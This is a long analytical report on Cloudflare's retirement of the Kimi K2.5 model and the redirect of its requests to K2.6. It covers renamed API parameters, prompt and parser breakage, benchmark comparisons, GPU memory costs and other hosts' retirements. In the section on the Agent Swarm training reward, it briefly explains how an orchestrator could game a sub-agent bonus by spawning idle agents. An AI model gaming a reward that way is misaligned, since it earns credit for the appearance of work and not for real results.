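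The library fix is weak evidence against translation. Since that fix, the library has forwarded `chat_template_kwargs` unchanged, and threepointone mentions no renaming for K2.6 when describing the change. But Cloudflare could translate the names on its own servers, where the alias operates. This would not be difficult. vLLM's *Kimi K3 reasoning parser*, written for a later Moonshot model, accepts either `thinking` or `enable_thinking`.

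No redirected customer seems to have publicly reported a bug either. This could be because Cloudflare translated the names, few programs used them, or the redirect never took place.

Cloudflare's *workers-ai-provider@3.1.12* fixed the switch for turning reasoning off. Programs using earlier versions of `workers-ai-provider` could not turn reasoning off that way, so the switch's new name made no difference to them.

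Even without knowing the answer, other developers could protect themselves by sending both switch names and reading whichever reasoning field was present. They would need to check that neither model rejected the extra name. The library also supports turning reasoning off with `reasoning_effort: null`, which Cloudflare lists for K2.6. That setting isn't among the renamed parts, so it may have been the safer choice for a program that had to work with both models.

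### Prompts and parsers tuned on K2.5

Developers usually write a prompt by trial and error, adding instructions when something goes wrong and stopping when the output looks right. A prompt developed this way on K2.5 has instructions for the problems K2.5 had, but none for what it did well without being asked. *AI Assurance* (2026) calls a prompt a "behavioural specification" that a new model may interpret differently, for example by following some instructions more strictly.

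A model change is especially likely to break requirements that the prompt doesn't state. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) compared three versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o and three of Meta's Llama 3 70B, checking how often each met individual requirements. Performance fell in 22.9% of cases when one version replaced another. When the prompt left a requirement out, the chance of a drop of more than 20% was 5.9%, nearly twice as high as when the prompt stated it. One GPT-4o update made the model 48% less likely to produce skimmable answers, although only the version date in the model's name had changed.

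A change in output format that a person would hardly notice can crash a parser, the code that extracts data from a model's answer. This could happen if K2.5 always returned only JSON (a standard format for structured data) and K2.6 sometimes adds a sentence before it. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) found similar differences among Anthropic's Claude models. Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in extra metadata, and Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript where the task called for Python. The test was small and manual, so it shows what can go wrong but not how often.

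A replacement model can call a different tool, fill in an argument differently, or answer directly when the program needs a tool call. The surrounding software can also cause failures. Until February 2026, one Workers AI endpoint marked every finished reply with "stop", even when the reply contained a tool call, so some client programs treated the conversation as complete and never ran the tool. In March, Cloudflare's *workers-ai-provider@3.1.5* fixed a bug that caused empty replies on later turns by adding K2.5's reasoning to the conversation as if it were part of the answer.

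None of this means K2.6 is worse than K2.5. A better model can still break a program that depended on its predecessor's habits.

### What happens when only the model changes?

*What Aggregate Scores Miss* (Xu and Wu, 2026) reports the closest test of replacing one model with another, in which the model ID was the only request setting that changed. Xu and Wu tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on 500 graduate-level knowledge questions, 100 hard mathematics problems and 300 instruction-following tests. Each model attempted each item 50 times, for a total of 135,000 replies across the three models.

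The 50 attempts let Xu and Wu separate real changes from luck. They counted an item as reliably worse only if the drop was statistically significant and the success rate fell by at least 20 percentage points. As a check, they randomly shuffled the labels showing which model gave each answer and repeated the analysis 1,000 times. In at least 95% of the shuffles, no item met both criteria.

| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Change in average score | Items reliably better | Items reliably worse |
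| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knowledge | +2.3 points | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| Mathematics | +7.3 points | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| Following instructions | +1.9 points | 11.3% | 8.3% |

So a customer could move to a model that scores higher on all three benchmarks and still find that it handles one in every twelve or twenty requests much less reliably.

The next upgrade, from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, shows that the effect of a model change can depend heavily on the parser. The instruction-following score fell by 3.9 points when the scoring software required exact compliance, but by only 0.04 points when it allowed small formatting differences. Average token use on those tests rose by 36%, and the 95th percentile rose more, from 3,339 tokens to 5,613. An output limit that had rarely mattered could start cutting off answers.

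These rates probably overstate the problem for an ordinary program. Xu and Wu deliberately chose benchmarks on which the models sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed, while a program that sorts emails sends many requests that any of these models would get right every time. They also tested only OpenAI's models, so the exact percentages may not apply to Kimi.

### How to test K2.6 before the deadline

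To compare the models during the 40 days when both were available, a developer would first have needed to collect real requests, including long and awkward ones. Cloudflare's AI Gateway can log requests along with their errors, delay, token use and cost.

The developer can then run the saved requests in three ways:

1. On K2.5, without any changes.
2. On K2.6, changing only the model ID.
3. On K2.6, changing the model ID and the two renamed parts.

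The second run shows roughly what the redirect would do if Cloudflare did not translate the old names. If its results are much worse than the third run's, the interface is the problem. If both runs are equally bad, the developer should look at the prompt or consider another model.

Trying each request once is not enough to tell whether it has become less reliable. In Xu and Wu's data, an item became reliably worse in 202 cases, but a single attempt on each model showed a change from right to wrong in only 87 of them. Single attempts showed 175 such changes in total, and half of those were not reliable drops. If K2.6 fails a request one time in five, one attempt has a 20% chance of revealing the failure, while ten attempts have an 89% chance.

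Replaying 100 steps like the coding agent's in the previous section, ten times each, would cost only about $36 to $99 on K2.6, depending on how much of the input was cached.

For each reply, the developer should record:

- whether the program's real parser accepts it
- whether it completes the task
- the number of input, cached and output tokens
- the delay, including the slowest replies as well as the average
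- the `model` field, and whether the reply hit its output limit

An agent needs an extra precaution because its tools can do things like send emails or delete files. The developer can test it on whole tasks with harmless copies of those tools. Replaying single steps would miss a mistake that only causes trouble later.

When a task fails, it's worth revising its prompt and running the test again before rejecting K2.6. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026), a framework from a company with more than a dozen AI products, warns against judging a new model with a prompt that doesn't suit it. *Prompt Migration* (2025) describes a similar structured process of testing and revision at the company Tursio. Tursio's first migration took a couple of months, and the process cut that to a couple of weeks. A team with tests ready could therefore have finished in the 22 days after Cloudflare's notice,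 but a team starting from nothing might not have.

Cloudflare describes the `model` field as the model used for the reply, but doesn't explain whether an aliased request returns the K2.5 name or the K2.6 name. If it returns the K2.5 name, a customer's logs would still show K2.5 long after K2.6 had taken over. A short request to the old ID after 30 May, with `enable_thinking` set to `false`, would have shown which name is returned and whether the alias translated the switch.

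### Should Cloudflare have returned an error instead?

Cloudflare's list of errors already includes one for retired models, HTTP status 410 ("gone"), which gives the retirement date and a pointer to the model catalogue. W&B, which also hosts models, gives at least two weeks' notice and then returns a 404 error for every request to a retired model.

An error makes the change hard to miss if somebody is monitoring the program. It also stops the program from spending money on a model its owner didn't choose or acting on untested answers. For a program that approves refunds or edits a database, stopping may be much better than continuing with a different model.

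Many developers are slow to respond to errors. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, searched GitHub for code changes that replaced retired models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Kim estimates that 82% of these changes came after the model had shut down. Of the late changes, only 9% came within a week and 55% within three months.

Not all of those delays were outages. Two people who checked a sample of Kim's data classified only 40% of the genuine late changes as repairs to a working product, and some of the other programs may not have been in use. The study also covers only public code changes whose descriptions name the old model. Still, it suggests that an error on 30 May would have left some K2.5 programs broken for weeks.

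Errors can also go unnoticed. In 8% of the genuine replacements in Kim's sample, the program had hidden the failure, for example by returning an empty result. One app for identifying dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time.

The alias was probably the right choice for most K2.5 customers. K2.6 came from the same developer and had similar capabilities, so an untested answer from it would usually be more useful than no answer. The alias is harder to justify for programs with strict parsers or tight output limits. Cloudflare could have helped the owners of those programs by mentioning the two interface changes again in its May notice.

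Cloudflare could also have combined the alias with a warning header in every reply, but it did not announce one. Kim recommends such a header, partly because email notices fail when the account that created the access key belongs to a contractor. A header reaches the running program, though somebody still has to write code that checks for it.

Cloudflare later scheduled K2.6 to stop responding on 20 November, 174 days after the redirect was due to begin. Unless Cloudflare then pointed the K2.5 ID at another model, the redirect would only have postponed the error for developers who had done nothing in May.

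## How do the two models differ in ability and behaviour?

Kimi K2.6 is clearly better than K2.5 at long jobs that involve tools, such as fixing code, researching a question on the web, or working across several apps. It is also much less likely to make up an answer. The gains are smaller on self-contained questions, and there is very little evidence about short, routine work such as sorting emails or extracting dates from invoices.

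### The same architecture

Moonshot's specifications for the two models are identical, including the 64 attention heads and the 400-million-parameter component that processes images. According to Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K2.6*, a host can reuse its K2.5 setup without changes. The differences in ability must therefore come mainly from training. Moonshot explained K2.5's training in a long technical report in February, but its release post for K2.6 covers only features and results.

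Cloudflare advertised a limit of 256,000 tokens for K2.5 and 262,100 for K2.6. The difference is almost certainly due to rounding, because "256K" in computing often means 256 × 1,024, or 262,144. Moonshot AI trained K2.5 on texts of up to 262,144 tokens, and Alibaba Cloud, which resells access to K2.5, lists the same limit. Moonshot also tested K2.6 at that length. If Cloudflare did cap K2.5 at 256,000, the difference was only 2.4%.

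Both models can reason before answering or answer immediately. K2.6 adds an option called "preserve thinking", which keeps the reasoning from earlier turns of a conversation. In Moonshot's example, the model lists five numbers in its reasoning but gives the user only three. If the user then asks for the other two, the model needs that earlier reasoning to answer correctly. The option is off by default, so a program redirected from K2.5 would not use it unless its developer turned it on.

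### Moonshot's test scores

Moonshot AI's release post, *Kimi K2.6*, has 33 rows with scores for both models, and K2.6 is ahead in all of them. Moonshot chose the tests and ran K2.6 on its own service. The company warns that other hosts may not reproduce the results and offers a tool for checking them.

Cloudflare quoted three of these scores when it launched K2.6: 83.2 on BrowseComp, 80.2 on SWE-bench Verified and 66.7 on Terminal-Bench 2.0. K2.5 scored 74.9, 76.8 and 50.8 on the same tests. Only the BrowseComp scores are close to directly comparable.

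Many of the K2.5 scores in the release post are the same as those in the February technical report, so Moonshot seems to have copied them instead of testing K2.5 again. The conditions nearly match for these five tests:

| Test | What the model has to do | K2.5 | K2.6 | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BrowseComp | Find obscure facts by browsing the web | 74.9 | 83.2 | 8.3 |
| DeepSearchQA | Compile complete answers from many web pages | 77.1 | 83.0 | 5.9 |
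| Humanity's Last Exam | Answer expert questions in many subjects, here without tools | 30.1 | 34.7 | 4.6 |
| IMO-AnswerBench | Solve olympiad-style maths problems | 81.8 | 86.0 | 4.2 |
| GPQA Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | 87.6 | 90.5 | 2.9 |

Even here, Moonshot changed one setting. For K2.5 it excluded the least likely 5% of options for each token, and for K2.6 it allowed all of them. That probably made little difference.

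K2.5 has two single-agent scores on BrowseComp. It scored 60.6 when a task failed as soon as it outgrew the context limit, and 74.9 when the software cleared the history and let the model continue. K2.6 scored 83.2 with the second method, 8.3 points higher. Comparing 83.2 with 60.6 would make the improvement look almost three times as large.

The conditions differ more for these four tests:

| Test | What the model has to do | K2.5 | K2.6 | Difference in conditions |
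| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix real bugs in open-source Python projects | 76.8 | 80.2 | Reasoning apparently off for K2.5, on for K2.6 |
| SWE-bench Pro | Make larger changes to real codebases | 50.7 | 58.6 | Same as above |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Complete jobs by typing commands into a terminal | 50.8 | 66.7 | Reasoning off for K2.5, on and preserved for K2.6 |
| WideSearch | Collect large sets of facts from the web | 72.7 | 80.8 | Only K2.6 could drop old tool results to free up space |

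According to the release post's footnotes, the K2.5 results were obtained with reasoning on, which contradicts the technical report. Moonshot AI found that K2.5 did best on SWE-bench without reasoning, so the comparison at least shows K2.5 at its best. K2.6 solved about 17 more of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a modest gain.

The 15.9-point gain on Terminal-Bench is harder to interpret. Moonshot turned off K2.5's reasoning for that test because the testing software could not handle it. Some of the gain may come from letting the model reason, which many K2.5 customers were already doing.

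K2.6 made its biggest gains in tests of agents that use many tools. The technical report has no K2.5 scores for these tests, so Moonshot must have obtained them later, but Moonshot doesn't fully explain how.

- Toolathlon, which has long tasks spread across many apps, went from 27.8 to 50.0.
- MCPMark, in which the model works with services such as code repositories and databases, went from 29.5 to 55.9.
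- APEX-Agents, which imitates work in banking, consulting and law, went from 11.5 to 27.9.

Differences in test conditions would have to be very large to explain gains of this size, so K2.6 is very likely much better at this kind of work. It still failed almost three-quarters of the APEX-Agents tasks.

Claw Eval, another test of agents, gives some idea of how consistent the models are, because each model tried each task three times. K2.5 succeeded at least once on 75.4% of tasks but all three times on only 52.3%, so 23.1% of tasks had mixed results. For K2.6 the figures were 80.9% and 62.3%, with 18.6% mixed. K2.6 is a bit more dependable, but it could still fail at a task it has completed before.

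Moonshot AI also describes a 12-hour session in which K2.6 made more than 4,000 tool calls and sped up a small AI model on a Mac from about 15 tokens a second to about 193. Moonshot gives no result for K2.5 on the same job, so the session doesn't help compare the two models.

### Images

Both models accept images and video, but Moonshot supports video for K2.6 only through its own service, so this comparison for Workers AI covers only images. K2.6 is slightly better at answering questions about an image directly, and much better when it can also write and run Python code, for example to crop or measure part of the image.

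| Test | K2.5 | K2.5 with Python | K2.6 | K2.6 with Python |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMMU-Pro (university-level questions with images) | 78.5 | 77.7 | 79.4 | 80.1 |
| CharXiv (charts from scientific papers) | 77.5 | 78.7 | 80.4 | 86.7 |
| MathVision (maths problems with diagrams) | 84.2 | 85.0 | 87.4 | 93.2 |
| BabyVision (simple visual puzzles) | 36.5 | 40.5 | 39.8 | 68.5 |

Python barely helped K2.5, which scored slightly lower with it on MMMU-Pro. K2.6 gained almost 29 points from Python on BabyVision. Without Python, K2.6 leads K2.5 by 0.9 to 3.3 points, and part of that lead could come from the longer answers Moonshot allowed K2.6 (about 98,000 tokens, against 64,000 for K2.5).

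K2.5's training may explain why Python helped it so little. Moonshot AI first used text-only examples to teach the model to use tools on images, because adding image examples worsened the results, possibly for lack of good ones. It later trained the model on image tasks, which also improved its scores on text-only tests, for instance from 84.3 to 86.4 on GPQA Diamond. Moonshot may have found better image examples for K2.6, but this is a guess.

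A customer's program has to provide the Python tool and run the code. Customers whose programs only upload a photo and request a caption should expect the smaller gain.

### Many agents at once

Moonshot calls its system of parallel sub-agents "Agent Swarm". An orchestrator agent has one tool for creating sub-agents and another for giving them tasks. Each sub-agent keeps its own history and sends back only its results, so the pages it reads don't fill up the orchestrator's context.

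Moonshot AI trained K2.5's orchestrator by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and gets a numerical reward for each attempt:

reward = λ₁ × (bonus for creating sub-agents) + λ₂ × (rate of finished subtasks) + (quality of the final result)

Without the first bonus, an orchestrator can end up doing everything itself. With that bonus alone, it could earn a reward by creating dozens of sub-agents with nothing useful to do, so the second term rewards finished work. Moonshot gradually reduced λ₁ and λ₂ to zero during training, so that eventually only the final result was rewarded.

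Moonshot also limited the number of steps, counting only the slowest sub-agent in each parallel group. If the orchestrator spends one step launching three sub-agents that take 10, 20 and 30 steps, the total is 31 instead of 61. This encourages the orchestrator to split the work evenly.

K2.6 can coordinate up to 300 sub-agents over 4,000 steps, compared with 100 sub-agents and 1,500 steps for K2.5. On BrowseComp, using a swarm of sub-agents raised K2.5's score from 74.9 to 78.4 and K2.6's from 83.2 to 86.3, so K2.6 scored higher without a swarm than K2.5 did with one. The swarm added about 3 points for both models, so the higher limits don't seem to have made it more useful on this test.

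Few Workers AI customers would have noticed the new limits. Calling either model starts a swarm only if the customer's program provides the two tools and runs the sub-agents. By August, Cloudflare allowed customers with prepaid credits 50 requests a minute, and even at that rate 300 sub-agents would need six minutes to send one request each.

### Independent tests

Artificial Analysis tested both models on AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of factual questions that penalises wrong answers but not admissions of ignorance. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model doesn't answer correctly. This rate fell from 65% for K2.5 to 39% for K2.6.

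K2.6 answered only slightly more questions correctly than K2.5 but gave fewer wrong answers, mostly because it declined to answer more often instead of guessing. The score is roughly the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. In January, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave K2.5 a score of −11 and a hallucination rate of 64%, which implies that it got about 32% of the questions right and 43% wrong. Artificial Analysis reported that K2.6 scored +6 and got 33% right, which implies that it got about 26% wrong.

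That is an improvement for a program that answers customers' questions. But a program that expects an answer every time might receive "I don't know" more often, so its developer should check how the program handles that.

The other independent comparison is GDPval-AA, which has models do realistic office work and ranks them by comparing their results in pairs. Open Source For You's *Kimi K2.6 Pushes Open-Weights AI To Within Three Points Of Frontier Models* reports a rating of 1520 for K2.6, up from 1309 for K2.5. Under the usual Elo formula, a 211-point lead means K2.6 would win about 77% of direct comparisons with K2.5. This independent result supports Moonshot's claim of a large gain on agent tasks.

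K2.6 also scored 96% on τ²-Bench Telecom, a simulation of customer support for a phone company. Artificial Analysis describes K2.6 as "maintaining" that score, which suggests K2.5 had scored about the same.

These results all compare two older models. By July, Moonshot's K3 scored 13 points higher than K2.6 on Artificial Analysis's overall index.

### Safety

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated an earlier Kimi model, K2 Thinking, in November 2025. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study with the UK government's AI Security Institute, covers a later model, K3. Neither evaluation tested K2.5 or K2.6, and it would be risky to apply the results to them because further training can change both what a model can do and what it refuses.

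Moonshot reported a score of 41.3 for K2.5 on CyberGym but gave no CyberGym score in the K2.6 release post. The benchmark tests whether a model can find known security flaws in real software from a short description. That ability is useful for an agent like the one Cloudflare uses to check its code, but also for an attacker. The post mentions "enhanced safety awareness" in long research tasks but gives no measurement, so a customer who relied on K2.5 to refuse certain requests would have had to test K2.6 on them.

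### Short tasks and fixed formats

The K2.6 release post leaves out most of the tests relevant to a customer with a simple, repetitive task. Moonshot AI tested K2.5 on following detailed instructions (75.6 on AdvancedIF), reading text in images (92.3 on OCRBench) and converting documents (88.8 on OmniDocBench), but gives no K2.6 scores for these tests.

Doubleword, a company that sells access to K2.6, lists a score of 76% for it on IFBench, an instruction-following test. This score can't be meaningfully compared with K2.5's 75.6 on AdvancedIF, which also tests instruction-following but uses different questions and scoring.

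Better scores on hard tests don't guarantee better results on easy ones. If K2.5 already sorted 99% of emails correctly, K2.6 could fix at most one mistake in every hundred emails. That gain is small compared with the risk that the output format changes. Similarly, Cloudflare has used K2.5 to review documentation, and K2.6's gains in fixing bugs don't show whether it is better at noticing an outdated paragraph.

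Speed may matter more than ability for these tasks. Artificial Analysis found that K2.6 on Moonshot's service took about 72 seconds to begin its answer with reasoning on and about 8 seconds with it off. There is no matching figure for K2.5. Cloudflare's servers may be faster or slower, and an easy question should need less reasoning than a typical test question. Still, the gap between the two settings is another reason to check the renamed reasoning switch.

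## Why would a host retire a model after ten weeks?

Cloudflare probably retired K2.5 because it didn't want to tie up scarce GPUs running two nearly identical trillion-parameter models. The only reason Cloudflare gave was that it was refreshing the catalogue "to make room for newer releases". The rest is inference, mostly from its engineers' posts about running large models, none of which discusses the retirement.

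"Room" more likely means GPU memory, since a web page can list any number of models. K2.5 needs 560 GB by itself, far more than the rest of the retirement list combined. Krasnov and Galicer's *How we built the most efficient inference engine for Cloudflare's network* gives two bytes per parameter as the usual size of uncompressed weights. At that size, one copy of every other model on the list would need a little under 300 GB in total.

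### How much memory does one copy need?

K2.5's weights take up 560 GB because they are already compressed to roughly 4.5 bits each. At two bytes per parameter, they would take up about 2,000 GB.

Eight H100s have about 80 GB left after loading the weights, according to Chen and colleagues' figures. Just over 30 GiB of that is free for the KV cache, and the engine presumably uses the rest as working memory. This is a tight fit even by Cloudflare's account. PyTorch's *TorchSpec* puts the minimum for serving K2.5 at 16 H100s, or eight H200s, which have 141 GB each.

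Cloudflare also runs prefill and decode on separate servers, and each server needs its own copy of the weights. The smallest such deployment would therefore take 16 H100s, not counting spare machines for busy periods.

K2.6's weights take up as much space as K2.5's but contain different numbers, so the two models can't share a copy. Together, their weights need 1,120 GB. Eight H200s have 1,128 GB of memory, which would leave only 8 GB for all conversations and the engine. InfoQ (2026) reports that Cloudflare's Unweight system shrinks weights by 15–22%. Even if it worked that well on weights that are already compressed, the two models would need more than 870 GB, far too much for eight H100s.

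Memory was still short in August. Cloudflare's *Smaller, faster, safer*, posted on 3 August, describes Kimi and Z.ai's GLM models as "very hard to serve efficiently because of memory constraints" and explains that the KV cache usually fills a GPU before the weights do. With the cache in its standard 16-bit format, Cloudflare could hold about 686,000 tokens of context for K2.6, enough for only two conversations of the maximum length. Switching to an 8-bit format doubled this to about 1.37 million tokens, enough for five.

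Cloudflare had also compressed GLM-5.2's weights from 705 GB to 421 GB. A company with plenty of spare GPUs would have had less need to do this, although it might have done so anyway to cut costs.

### Why do two half-used models waste GPUs?

To generate a token, a GPU has to read the model's weights from memory, which takes longer than the arithmetic. A host can save time by batching requests, so that many of them share each read. But *Aegaeon* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) notes that requests for different models can't go in the same batch. K2.5 and K2.6 requests therefore need separate reads, even though the models have the same architecture.

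Suppose each model has 32 requests in progress on its own set of GPUs, and each set could handle 64. Cloudflare measured K2.6's speed at both levels with the 8-bit cache. K2.5 should perform about the same.

| | Two models, 32 requests each | One model, 64 requests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sets of GPUs | 2 | 1 |
| Output tokens per second, per set | 1,489 | 2,192 |
| Output tokens per second, per request | 47 | 34 |

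Moving everyone to one model frees a set of GPUs, and the remaining set produces 47% more tokens than before, but customers' answers arrive about a quarter more slowly. Running two models wastes much more GPU capacity when one is nearly idle, because a set working on a single request produces only 125 tokens per second.

The redirect freed GPUs only if K2.5's GPUs had spare capacity or some of its customers left. If those GPUs had been full, the customers who moved to K2.6 would have needed just as many there. Cloudflare hasn't published how busy either model was.

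Underused GPUs are common at other hosts. Xiang and colleagues found that 94.1% of the 779 models in an Alibaba service received only 1.35% of requests but occupied 17.7% of its 30,000 GPUs. Those models were unpopular, which K2.5 clearly wasn't in April. K2.5 could have become unpopular as customers moved to K2.6, though its lower price gave some of them a reason to stay.

The timing also fits. Cloudflare added K2.7 Code, another trillion-parameter model, 13 days after K2.5's planned retirement, and GLM-5.2 four days later. Chen and colleagues had already said in April that more models were coming. But Cloudflare ran K2.5 and K2.6 together for 40 days, so it could host more than one model of this size. It may have had the GPUs to keep K2.5 and decided that a newer model was a better use of them.

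### Could Cloudflare have loaded K2.5 only when someone needed it?

The best argument against the memory explanation is that a host doesn't have to keep an idle model on its GPUs. Chen and colleagues report that Infire can start serving K2.5 in under 20 seconds, so Cloudflare could in principle have unloaded the model during quiet periods and reloaded it for the next request.

*ModelLess* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at another host, Ant Group, that puts idle models to "sleep" by moving their weights from the GPUs to the server's ordinary memory. GLM-5.2 wakes in about four seconds, compared with more than four minutes for a full restart.

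This works best for models with long gaps between requests. *C2CServe* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined three weeks of traffic for 89 models at Alibaba and found that the median active model was idle for 96% of hours. SQLCoder may well have had a similar pattern on Workers AI. But K2.5 had customers around the world and agents that could run all night, so it may rarely have been idle for even a minute.

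Frequent waking is a problem too. Shi and colleagues replayed a week of traffic for rarely used models and assumed each would sleep after a minute without requests. New requests would have woken each GPU about 99 times a day, and the median sleep would have lasted 62 seconds. If each start took 20 seconds, many K2.5 customers would have noticed the delay.

The 20-second figure may not have applied for long either, because it was for Infire, and by August Cloudflare was running its production traffic on SGLang, an open-source engine. Restarts took more than four minutes on Ant Group's system, which also uses SGLang.

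### Which tuning belongs to one model?

Most of the work Cloudflare put into K2.5 would have carried over to K2.6. The split between prefill and decode, the shared KV cache and the session header don't depend on the exact weights.

Cloudflare also wrote custom kernels for K2.5. Kernels are the small programs that do a model's calculations on a GPU, and engineers can tune them to the sizes of the model's layers. K2.6 has the same layer sizes, so the kernels should have needed little or no change.

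The draft model is more closely tied to K2.5. It is a small model that guesses the next few tokens, which K2.5 checks in a single pass. This is faster than generating them one at a time, and bad guesses reduce speed without lowering the quality of the answer. A draft model learns to predict one model's output, so its guesses get worse when that model changes.

The loss from reusing a draft model with a newer version may be small. Novita's *Kimi-K2.6 DSpark speculator* describes a draft model trained for K2.6 that also works with K2.7 Code, with only about 11% fewer tokens accepted per check. Novita didn't test the move from K2.5 to K2.6, so the drop there could be larger.

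Cloudflare could also have replaced the draft model. PyTorch reports that training one for K2.5 took 1,500 GPU-hours on H200s, or about eight days on eight GPUs. The resulting model raised output speed by 60% for a single request and 26% for a batch of 16. vLLM's *EAGLE 3.1* (2026) announced a free draft model for K2.6 on 26 May, four days before the redirect was due. NVIDIA (2026) released another on 3 June.

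So tuning was neither a strong reason to keep K2.5 nor a serious obstacle to replacing it. But if Cloudflare had kept both models, engineers would have had to test every software update on each of them, including an especially large one, the move to SGLang.

### Did Cloudflare want more money per token?

Cloudflare earns more from the same GPUs when they run K2.6. At 2,192 output tokens per second, a set of GPUs would bring in about $24 an hour from output at K2.5's price and $32 at K2.6's. The two models should cost about the same to run, so the extra $8 or so would be profit unless Cloudflare owed Moonshot a share.

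That gives Cloudflare a motive, but there is no evidence that it acted on it. No internal document or comment to investors about moving customers to more expensive models has surfaced. Some of Cloudflare's behavior also doesn't fit this explanation very well. It kept the cheaper model for 20 extra days, warned customers about the price, and charged no more for K2.6 than Moonshot did. Two of its three suggested replacements cost much less than K2.5.

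Cloudflare could also have raised K2.5's price without retiring it. Higher revenue was probably a welcome side effect and may have made the decision easier.

### Did Moonshot want hosts to drop the old model?

Moonshot had some reason to prefer K2.6, which was its better model and had a higher list price. It also retired K2.5 from its own service. The only public sign that Moonshot influenced Cloudflare is their partnership on the K2.6 launch, which doesn't show that they agreed to remove K2.5.

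Moonshot seems unlikely to have pushed for the retirement. If it had, other hosts would probably have dropped K2.5 at about the same time, but five still listed prices for it in November. Nebius scheduled its removal for 22 June, but in a batch with models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and several other developers, so it seems to have been clearing out its own catalogue. Moonshot also couldn't simply switch the model off elsewhere, since the weights are public.

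### Had customers stopped using K2.5?

Usage figures from late April or May would answer this, but Cloudflare hasn't published any. The earlier evidence, including the security agent's heavy use, suggests strong demand. In April, Chen and colleagues described a period when request volume rose while the number of GPUs stayed the same.

K2.6 arrived four days after that post, so demand for K2.5 could have fallen quickly without any public record of it. Cloudflare may have extended K2.5's availability to 30 May because some customers still depended on it.

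A moderate fall in demand would fit the memory explanation better than a collapse, because a model that almost nobody uses can stay unloaded most of the time and cost very little. A model is expensive to host when it gets enough requests that it has to stay loaded but too few to fill its GPUs.

### What would it have cost to keep K2.5?

At an illustrative $2 an hour per H100, the minimum of 16 would cost about $23,000 a month to run, whether or not anyone used them.

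K2.5 earned about $0.22 per million tokens at list prices, assuming the security agent's likely mix of tokens. It would have needed around 105 billion tokens a month just to pay for its GPUs. That is twice what Cloudflare's own staff used across all of Workers AI in the 30 days for which it published figures. At K2.6's prices, the break-even point would fall to about 68 billion tokens a month.

But raising the price would also have driven customers away. At the same price as K2.6, K2.5 would have appealed mainly to people who needed that exact model, such as those who had tuned their prompts on it and couldn't test a replacement in time. They may have been too few to reach 68 billion tokens, and an even higher price would have left fewer.

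Dedicated machines would have solved this for Cloudflare by making the customer pay for the GPUs even when they were idle. In March, Chen and colleagues mentioned dedicated instances as an option for large organisations. At the same assumed $2 per GPU per hour, eight H100s would cost about $11,500 a month before any markup. A company running agents for thousands of employees might pay that to avoid a rushed migration, but it would make no sense for a customer who spends a few dollars a month.

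Cloudflare didn't offer K2.5 on dedicated machines in its notice, though a large customer could have asked. Nebius told its customers to contact sales about dedicated endpoints if they couldn't find the option they wanted.

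## How do other model retirements compare?

Cloudflare gave K2.5 customers less notice than OpenAI or Anthropic normally gives, but more than it gave in its other recent retirements. Redirecting requests to K2.6 was unusual, because Moonshot and most other hosts return an error once a model is gone. Cloudflare also chose an error for K2.6's retirement. Anyone who wanted to keep using K2.5 could still buy access from other hosts in late November.

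### Cloudflare's other retirements

In June 2024, Cloudflare gave customers 19 days to stop using a compressed version of Llama 2 7B. It planned to answer any remaining requests with a similarly compressed version of the newer Llama 3 8B, which was free on Workers AI for a limited time. Customers who did nothing would therefore have paid less at first, whereas those who did nothing about K2.5 faced a larger bill after the redirect to K2.6.

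| Notice | What Cloudflare planned to retire | Days' notice | Later requests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 11 June 2024 | Llama 2 7B | 19 | Answered by Llama 3 8B |
| 18 September 2025 | 19 older models | 13 | Not stated |
| 8 May 2026 | 18 model IDs, including K2.5 | 22 | K2.6 answers for K2.5, others not stated |
| 5 November 2026 | 24 model IDs, including K2.6 | 15 | Error |

If the 2024 redirect worked as announced, a program left unchanged since early that year would have run on Llama 3 for 23 months. It would then have lost access to Llama 3 too, because both IDs were on the May 2026 list.

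The 2025 batch of retirements was harder on customers in some ways. It included very small models, such as a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, and Cloudflare suggested Llama 4 and OpenAI's gpt-oss as replacements. The gpt-oss model it linked to has about 120 billion parameters, some 240 times as many as the Qwen model. A customer using the Qwen model for a simple, cheap job would have had 13 days to find out whether a model that large made sense for it.

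Cloudflare retired K2.6 in November. According to Releasebot, it first set the date for 15 November, then moved it to the 20th. Requests after that would fail with a 410 error, and Cloudflare announced no redirect. Any K2.5 requests still being redirected to K2.6 would presumably have failed too.

The November notice may also help explain why the announcement of K2.5's original date is missing. Releasebot first saw the notice on 6 November and modified its copy on the 11th. The current text, still dated 5 November, says what the date "originally" was, much like the May notice. Releasebot doesn't record what changed, but Cloudflare may well have edited the November notice in place, which makes it slightly more likely that it did the same in May.

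Going by the announced dates, K2.5's 72 days on Workers AI still look short next to 214 for K2.6, 161 for K2.7 Code and 157 for GLM-5.2. But the November list included `deepseek-v4-pro-0813`. If "0813" is its release date, Cloudflare hosted that version for 99 days at most. A customer who picks a very large model on Workers AI should probably plan to replace it within months.

Cloudflare recommended DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 for customers who needed a frontier model, but no Kimi model. K3 would have been the obvious successor, but it has 2.8 trillion parameters, so at K2.5's level of compression it would need almost three times the memory. Its licence is also stricter. Willison (2026) quotes a clause requiring companies that sell access to models and have more than $20 million in revenue over 12 months to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use. Either the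 memory requirement or the licence could explain why Cloudflare didn't recommend K3, but Cloudflare hasn't given a reason.

Customers did get one improvement on 4 November, the day before the notice, when Cloudflare added model aliases to AI Gateway. A customer can now create a name such as `custom/support-fast`, assign several models to it, and have the gateway try the next model if a request fails. The customer's program contains only the alias, so they can replace a model by changing a setting. An alias also redirects requests, but the customer chooses the model and can test it first.

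### Moonshot's retirements of K2.5 and K2.6

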